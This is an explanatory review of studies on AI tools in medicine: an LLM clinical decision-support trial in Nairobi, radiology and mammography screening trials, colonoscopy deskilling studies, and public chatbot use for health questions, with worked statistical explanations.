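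The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnosis and 71% higher for treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654).

The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The raw odds ratio, which divides the odds with AI by the odds without it, is 1.08, or slightly more failures with AI. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or fewer failures with AI. Public accounts of the trial differ in which result they report. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw failure rates of 2.2% with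 AI and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public describes a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

The two figures can point in opposite directions if patients with AI were more likely to attend clinics where treatment fails more often. In this hypothetical example, AI lowers the failure rate in both clinics but seems to raise it overall:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
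|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

The real trial had imbalances of this kind because it randomized clinicians, not patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjustment also allows for differences between individual clinicians, so a single clinician with many failures affects the result less than in the raw totals. The published tables don't show failures by clinic or clinician, so it's unclear which correction reversed the direction of the result.

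The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, since the tool didn't cause the uneven spread of patients. But it is weak evidence of a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI, but these are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer sick patients

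Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The earlier study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If treatment errors caused every failure and all errors were equally dangerous, preventing 13% of errors would prevent 13% of failures, reducing them from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

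Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so recovery can be a misleading measure of quality. Patient behavior can be misleading too. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients whose medications were all appropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients may have been more satisfied when they got the drugs they wanted. If so, a clinician who rightly refuses an antibiotic could appear to fail more often.

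Alternatively, the AI may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved a few hundred patients or fewer, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model for each patient.

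The control group may also have learned from the tool before the trial. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI. This suggests that they had begun to avoid some mistakes without being told. The trial recruited from the same clinics days later. If many of the same clinicians took part and the researchers assigned them to new groups, some of the control group had just spent weeks using the tool, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

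### Good advice that clinicians did not fully follow

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3% and rejected 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

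Bad advice can explain few of those 716 unjustified decisions. The panel rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the decisions concerned advice it thought was at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians rejected advice outright only 232 times, so if the panel approved whenever they followed advice in full, they accepted only part of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions.

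The panel's verdicts could be too harsh, because its members read the record, while the clinician had met the patient and knew what the pharmacy had in stock. One clinician complained to Korom and colleagues that the tool kept flagging injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Red alerts also come from visits where something already looked wrong, so the 71.6% doesn't describe clinicians' decisions in general.

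Clinicians also usually left their plans unchanged with the earlier version, which gave advice on request. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of those visits. In 62% of them, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. When the original notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led clinicians to reduce it in only about 22% of cases. But when the advice itself was harmful, at least part of it appeared in the final notes in 58% of cases (67 of 115).

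The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The comparison is not quite fair, because following helpful advice usually meant changing something. When the researchers looked again at the cases rated most harmful, they found many in which the model's advice matched a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing. Both percentages may therefore reflect a tendency to stick with the original plan rather than a preference for bad advice.

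The consultants in the strategy experiment seem to have made the opposite mistake, relying too much on a wrong recommendation. One reason may be that a consultant could read GPT-4's answer before forming an opinion, while a clinical officer had already written down a plan when the alert arrived. Automatic alerts reach clinicians who are wrong but too confident to ask for help, though they don't ensure that these clinicians will change their minds. Penda's coaching seems to have helped, but the trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

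### Would experienced physicians benefit?

Neither study reports whether the tool helped inexperienced clinicians more than experienced ones. Agweyu and colleagues compared its effects only by the patient's age, the type of condition and the time of the visit. One analysis adjusted for each clinician's years since qualifying and time at Penda, which accounts for differences in failure rates between clinicians with more and less experience but doesn't show whether AI changed those rates by different amounts. With only 196 failures in total, a comparison of those changes would be very imprecise, but the 2,000 rated notes might reveal a difference.

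Without that evidence, the best guide is the unaided error rate. AI Consult prevented about 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits among clinicians who would otherwise have made about 35. If an experienced physician made 10 errors per 100 visits and the tool prevented the same 16% of them, it would prevent fewer than two. The share could be smaller if the physician's remaining mistakes are ones a model is also likely to miss. Experience also may not make people better at using advice, since radiologists are specialists and still respond to AI in very different ways.

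Clinicians with medical degrees may still have room for improvement. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five AI models with 51 Kenyan medical graduates on written cases. Physicians rated the models higher in 9 of 11 areas. For following medical guidelines, the graduates averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. But more than half of the graduates had less than a year of experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop. The results show that AI might help new doctors, but they provide little evidence about doctors with 20 years of practice.

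Penda's clinics already had regular audits and an older system of automatic reminders. The benefit of AI Consult could be larger in Kenyan clinics with weaker care, because they would have more errors to prevent. But AI Consult needs detailed electronic notes and a reliable internet connection, and the clinics with the most errors may be the least likely to have either.

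## Doctors reading medical images

Studies of doctors who read X-rays and other medical images conflict on whether experienced clinicians gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, which the Nairobi studies did not test. Experience did not predict who gained from AI on chest X-rays, but novices gained most on brain scans. In a Swedish breast screening trial, AI replaced a second radiologist in cases selected by a fixed rule, and the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. A Polish study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors who work with AI may do worse when it is switched off.

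### Chest X-rays and 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 possible findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. With AI, the radiologist also saw the model's probability. The error was the distance between the radiologist's probability and a reference probability. If the reference was 80 and a radiologist's answer moved from 65 to 72 with AI, the error fell from 15 to 8.

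On average, AI barely changed the size of the errors. Individual radiologists' results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the spread in results was luck, because each radiologist read only 60 patients' X-rays. Yu and colleagues therefore pulled each radiologist's estimated gain toward the group average, a method called empirical Bayes shrinkage. After this adjustment, the half with better results still gained 0.47 points on average, and the other half lost 0.36. The adjusted estimates would have been nearly identical if luck had explained all the differences.

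The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would gain, using years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools. The group they thought would gain more had an improvement of 0.07 points, and the other group had one of 0.09.

Unaided accuracy was not clearly a better predictor of how much doctors gained from AI. In an initial analysis, each additional point of unaided error went with a gain that was 0.36 points larger, but regression to the mean inflated this figure. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided error on one set of patients and the gain on another, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

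A score based on a few dozen patients is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes a real link look weaker than it is. The researchers estimated the noise and scaled up their estimate of the link to compensate, but it was still not statistically significant. The estimate was positive, however, as it was in Martin's analysis of 227 radiologists. Both results are compatible with a modest link that is too weak to use for deciding which individual radiologists should get the tool.

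The AI's accuracy mattered more. When the probability it gave was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 17 points. Radiologists evidently had trouble recognizing even some very bad predictions.

### Brain scans and the advantage of novices

*Performing Best When Needed Least* (Schramm, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Radiology, found that results differed clearly with doctors' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, 12 doctors each examined 40 brain MRI scans, described what they saw and listed their three most likely diagnoses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on the description, and the doctor could revise the list. A list counted as correct if it included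 the right diagnosis.

| Doctors (four in each group) | Correct alone | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Share of errors removed | Language models alone, using these doctors' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 34% | 63.2% to 67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 36% | 71.8% to 77.6% |
| Specialists in brain imaging | 83.1% | 87.5% | 26% | 78.8% to 83.8% |

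The last column covers GPT-4.1 and two other models. The specialists' gain was not statistically significant.

Novices gained more than four times as many percentage points as the specialists, mainly because they started with more errors. The share of errors each group removed differed much less. Novices would have done at least as well by copying the model's list, because all three models scored higher than the novices' revised answers. The specialists did better with GPT-4.1 than any of the models did alone. They gave the models better descriptions and were presumably better at judging the suggestions.

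Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because Schramm and colleagues grouped the doctors by training, not by their scores. But every doctor gave their second answer after seeing the AI's suggestions, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the case twice. The cases were also unusually difficult, and each group had only four doctors.

The MRI results may differ from the chest X-ray results because the MRI study tested people with a wider range of experience. Everyone in the X-ray experiment was a radiologist, while the least experienced group in the MRI study had no formal radiology training. The two studies also provided different kinds of help. A list of possible diseases can remind a novice of one they had forgotten, but a probability of pneumonia only helps someone who can judge whether to believe it.

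However, inexperienced doctors don't always have the worst unaided results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 13 doctors in Norway. The seven less experienced doctors had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. With AI, the share of their examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. For the six more experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a significant change.

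The doctors who gained from AI assistance were already reporting more polyps than those who did not. Their unaided work was not necessarily better, because their patients were somewhat different and these doctors may have overestimated the size of small polyps. Still, a hospital can't assume that its newest doctors have the highest unaided error rates.

### One radiologist or two in Swedish breast screening

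In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI group worked:

1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
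2. One radiologist reads mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the mammogram. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then turns on marks that show suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests or refers the case to a meeting of two radiologists.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI mostly replaced a second reader's judgment. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group got a score of 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, compared with 109,692 in the other.

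The rule removed second readers from the scans least likely to show cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of those with a score of 10, but in only about one in 1,000 of the rest. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women overall. A second reader would presumably add even fewer among women with low scores.

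A single reader could also miss cancers with low scores, and the count would not include them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this result. The other counts in the table come from Hernström and colleagues.

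| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and the trial did show this, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

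The increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret because extra diagnoses raise sensitivity whether or not they help the women concerned. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Sensitivity was therefore about 80% with AI (338 of 420 known cancers) and 74% without it (262 of 355). Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. If screening with AI had found the same 338 cancers but the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

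Some of the additional cancers would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. The evidence is mixed. Hernström and colleagues found 58 more small invasive tumors in the AI group, which suggests earlier detection. Each group had three low-grade tumors confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, the same women should have fewer advanced cancers at later screenings.

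The trial compares two whole procedures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scores and how much from the marks. The human baseline was also demanding, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. The result doesn't show what would happen in a program with less experienced readers, or in one where a single radiologist reads each mammogram and there is no second reader to replace.

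### Assigning cases by rule or by choice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed breast screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists in Germany. The radiologists chose whether to use AI for each mammogram. Two radiologists still read each one, and it counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI software.

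The AI assessed every mammogram in the background, so the researchers could compare the two groups. It classed 59.4% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group. Radiologists were therefore more likely to use AI on easier cases. They also varied in how much they used it and in how many women they recall.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each mammogram was to end up in the AI group, based on who read it and how the AI assessed it. They then gave more weight to mammograms that ended up in the less likely group. A mammogram with a 90% chance of being in the AI group got a weight of 0.1 if it was there and 0.9 if it was not. This weighting makes the groups alike on those two factors.

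| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The raw figures suggest that AI led to 16% more recalls, while the weighted ones show slightly fewer. The weighted figures are probably closer to the truth, but they can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure. For example, a radiologist might turn to AI because a mammogram looks odd in a way that the AI's assessment doesn't reflect. It is somewhat reassuring that the researchers found almost no effect when they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI.

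The Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to the two procedures. Within the AI group, the rule determined which mammograms went without a second reader, so an overconfident radiologist could not skip the second reading because a case seemed easy. In Nairobi, by contrast, clinicians had often skipped an optional tool when a case seemed familiar. The Swedish software also scored more than 99% of the mammograms in its group, so the effect of having access to it was almost the same as the effect of using it.

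A rule also makes the result easier to reproduce. If another clinic lets its doctors choose, they may delegate quite different cases from those in the original study. A clinic that applies the same cutoff to similar women will delegate similar cases, as long as the software scores its mammograms the same way. The Swedish trial used one brand of mammography machine and one AI system, so clinics with different equipment would need to check that the scoring is the same.

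The disadvantage is that a rule makes the same mistake every time. If the AI gives low scores to a certain type of cancer, nearly every woman with that type loses the second reader. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the group without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but an overall improvement could hide a pattern like this.

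The rule also left important decisions to the radiologists. They were supposed to recall every woman whose mammogram was in the riskiest 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had recalled all of them, false alarms would have risen sharply.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

All these comparisons depend on how well doctors perform without AI, and working with AI may change that. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

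The centers introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

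| Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in attention rather than a loss of skill, and the data don't show which occurred.

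The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Around the same time, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its national screening program, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know how long each inspection took or, for more than a third of patients, the reason for the examination.

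The fall was also uneven across doctors and centers. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the two centers where they were initially highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. This would explain the differences between centers better than the overall fall, since nothing suggests that the researchers chose these centers because their rates had been unusually high in the previous three months.

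It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI arrived as before, and slightly more cancers. The missed growths may have been mostly small, but the study included too few advanced adenomas and cancers to rule out a meaningful decline in how often doctors found them.

### Later studies of unaided skill

The Norwegian study is the closest comparison, because its doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. In the last phase, the experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% in the first. After adjusting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding one were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A modest loss is still possible, but the 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma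 in Poland lies outside that range.

The inexperienced doctors showed no clear lasting benefit from AI either. Their raw rate rose from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The study could also have missed a lasting gain or loss because some doctors did so few examinations.

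The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors did their final examinations after AI had been removed altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. A doctor who will have AI again tomorrow may look less carefully today, but start looking carefully again once AI is permanently removed. The studies also used different AI systems and measures of success, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

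Other evidence suggests that doctors may learn from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

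### Why a human baseline may not last

If the Polish decline was real, AI can look like a benefit or a harm depending on when researchers measured the human baseline. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is about 3 points better than the same doctors on days without AI, but about 3 points worse than before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant.

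The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI should compare it with how its doctors perform before they have used it. A hospital whose system breaks down for a day needs to know how its doctors perform without AI once they are used to having it. For a hospital that plans to remove AI permanently, the Norwegian results suggest that doctors' performance before they used AI may be the better guide.

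A decline would also violate the error-change formula's assumption that each delegated decision is separate from the rest. In Poland, the patients harmed would have been those examined without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 24.0% of all examinations after AI arrived, down from 28.4% before. Comparing AI days with other days would not show that fall.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect earlier randomized trials, which together found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials alternated between working with and without AI, their unaided performance may have been worse than usual, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. Randomly assigning patients doesn't prevent this, because the same doctors treat both groups, but a trial could prevent it by assigning some doctors to work without AI throughout.

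The Swedish mammography trial could have the same problem. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so those who read without AI were also using it regularly. But without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the screening program's rate before the trial. This is evidence against a large decline in detection, though the confidence interval (4.4 to 5.6) doesn't rule out a small one.

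## Members of the public asking medical questions

When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom at home, usually no professional checks the answer. The judgment the chatbot replaces also varies, because without it one person would have guessed, another would have searched the web or asked a friend, and another would have gone to a doctor. The same advice can be better than a guess but worse than a doctor's advice. A large randomized trial found that chatbots were no better than people's usual sources, but it used models from 2024. Surveys suggest that most people use chatbots alongside doctors, while smaller groups either can't get care or skip it.

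### Chatbots compared with ordinary web searches

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in a medical scenario. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice.

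The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
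| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, a news report on the study, gives the control group's figures. People chose the wrong action about 57% of the time both with and without a chatbot, but the chatbots made them worse at naming conditions. The choice of action probably matters more, because someone who goes to the emergency department with the wrong disease in mind will still see a doctor.

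The 94.9% somewhat overstates how well the models did. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models were also much worse at choosing an action than at identifying conditions, and someone who copied their choice would have been wrong 44% of the time.

Participants in the chatbot groups had to use the model at least once per scenario, so the trial avoided the bias that arises when people choose whether to consult a chatbot. But it included people who would never ask a chatbot about their health, and those who do ask may be better or worse at it. The scenarios were also imaginary, a limitation that Ethan Goh of Stanford University raised in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A person with a real headache knows more about it than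 a written scenario contains, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

### Where information was lost

The models were less accurate when they had to rely on what people told them. They named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never mentioned any more symptoms.

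Doctors fill such gaps by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

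Participants also often left relevant conditions from the conversation out of their answers. About 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition, but fewer than 35% of final answers did. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

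Common safety tests would have missed these problems. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its scores also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. Scores on medical licensing exam questions were no better at predicting people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

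### Tests with newer models

OpenAI told The Star that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. But the models in the trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. To help people more, newer models would have to ask better questions, give advice that is easier to follow, and choose the right action more often.

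*CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a reply that ChatGPT 5.5 gave to a dizzy user in May 2026. The right next step was to ask for specific missing information, but ChatGPT did so only at the end of its reply, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which is meant to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. It typically advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the emergencies it misjudged.

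When the case description mentioned family or friends who downplayed the symptoms, the chatbot's advice in borderline cases changed much more often, mostly toward less urgent care. A chatbot may therefore pass on a friend's bad advice instead of replacing it. But the test involved no human users, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without the chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who used their ordinary sources also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

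Two studies with real users have other gaps. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed people about their symptoms. The researchers later gave the transcripts to newer Gemini models. This shows how well those models reason from a finished interview, but not whether they would have asked better questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used either of the two specialized versions were more likely to feel prepared than those who used the basic one. Since everyone had a chatbot, the study can't show whether any of the three was better than no chatbot.

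*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long experiment at a large Chinese hospital that included patients without a chatbot. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments, and only 17% of those patients used it.

| Outcome | Rate without access | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit led to a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
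| Visit included a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Patient returned to the hospital within two weeks | not given | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

These changes match the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The physician still made the final decision, so the chatbot affected care by changing what patients knew and asked for.

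Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better or worse off. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary and others may have been needed, but nobody judged which. The fall in return visits was only marginally significant, and patients with access also said they were less willing to follow their doctor's advice. The experiment can't show what happens when a chatbot replaces the visit, because everyone in it already had an appointment.

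### Who asks, and what they would otherwise do

About a third of American adults ask chatbots about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, found that 48% of people with high incomes did so, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. College graduates also used chatbots for health more than people with less education. The typical user therefore has a doctor, though people without one use chatbots too. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that insured and uninsured adults were about equally likely to ask AI about physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had asked about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

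The most detailed evidence on what people would otherwise have done comes from a survey of more than 5,500 American adults, which West Health and the polling company Gallup ran in late 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports most of the results below, and West Health gives the figures for people who did not want to pay or lacked time. All the figures are for people who had asked AI about health in the previous 30 days, and one person could give several answers.

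| What users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Used AI to do their own research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Used AI because they did not want to pay for a visit | 27% |
| Used AI because they did not have time for a visit | 21% |
| Used AI because they could not get access to a provider | 16% |
| Used AI because they could not pay for a visit | 14% |
| Skipped a visit because of AI's advice | 14% |

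People who could not pay or could not find a provider lacked care. Those who did not want to pay or did not have time could perhaps have seen a doctor, so AI may have replaced one for them. The last row is the most direct evidence that it did, because West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* concerns a provider the person "otherwise would have seen".

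Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit in this way. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 25% of adults had ever asked AI for health information or advice. There are roughly 265 million American adults, and 14% of a quarter of them is about 9 million. Either number is large, but a skipped visit isn't necessarily a mistake, since many symptoms go away without treatment.

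People also don't always know what they would have done without AI. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest may have had questions they would never have taken to a doctor.

Chatbots lead some people to see a doctor and others to delay. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 22.3% of participants had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, while 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. The total number of visits might hardly change, but the effect on health depends on whether the people who needed care went.

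People also don't always follow the advice. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, studied the symptom checker Symptomate, which offers both a chatbot and a traditional questionnaire. Among chatbot users who answered a follow-up question, 85.4% of those advised to care for themselves intended to do so, but only 23.7% of those advised to go to an emergency room intended to go. The corresponding shares for the questionnaire were 61.9% and 10.5%. The two groups may not be comparable, because users chose which version to use and far more of the chatbot's users answered the question. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Symptomate.

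All of this evidence relies on what people report or intend. *Patient use of AI chatbots* (Hutnyan, 2026) concludes that researchers still know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI chatbots on their own.

### One chatbot with opposite effects

Suppose that people who rely on a chatbot end up with the wrong care 30% of the time. Without it, people who can't see a doctor would guess or search the web and end up with the wrong care 45% of the time, while those who can see one would end up with the wrong care 10% of the time if they went. These rates are hypothetical.

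| Who asks | Number of people | Errors without the chatbot | Errors with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can't get care | 1,000 | 450 | 300 | 150 fewer |
| People who skip a visit because of the chatbot | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 200 more |
| People who see a doctor anyway | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | none |

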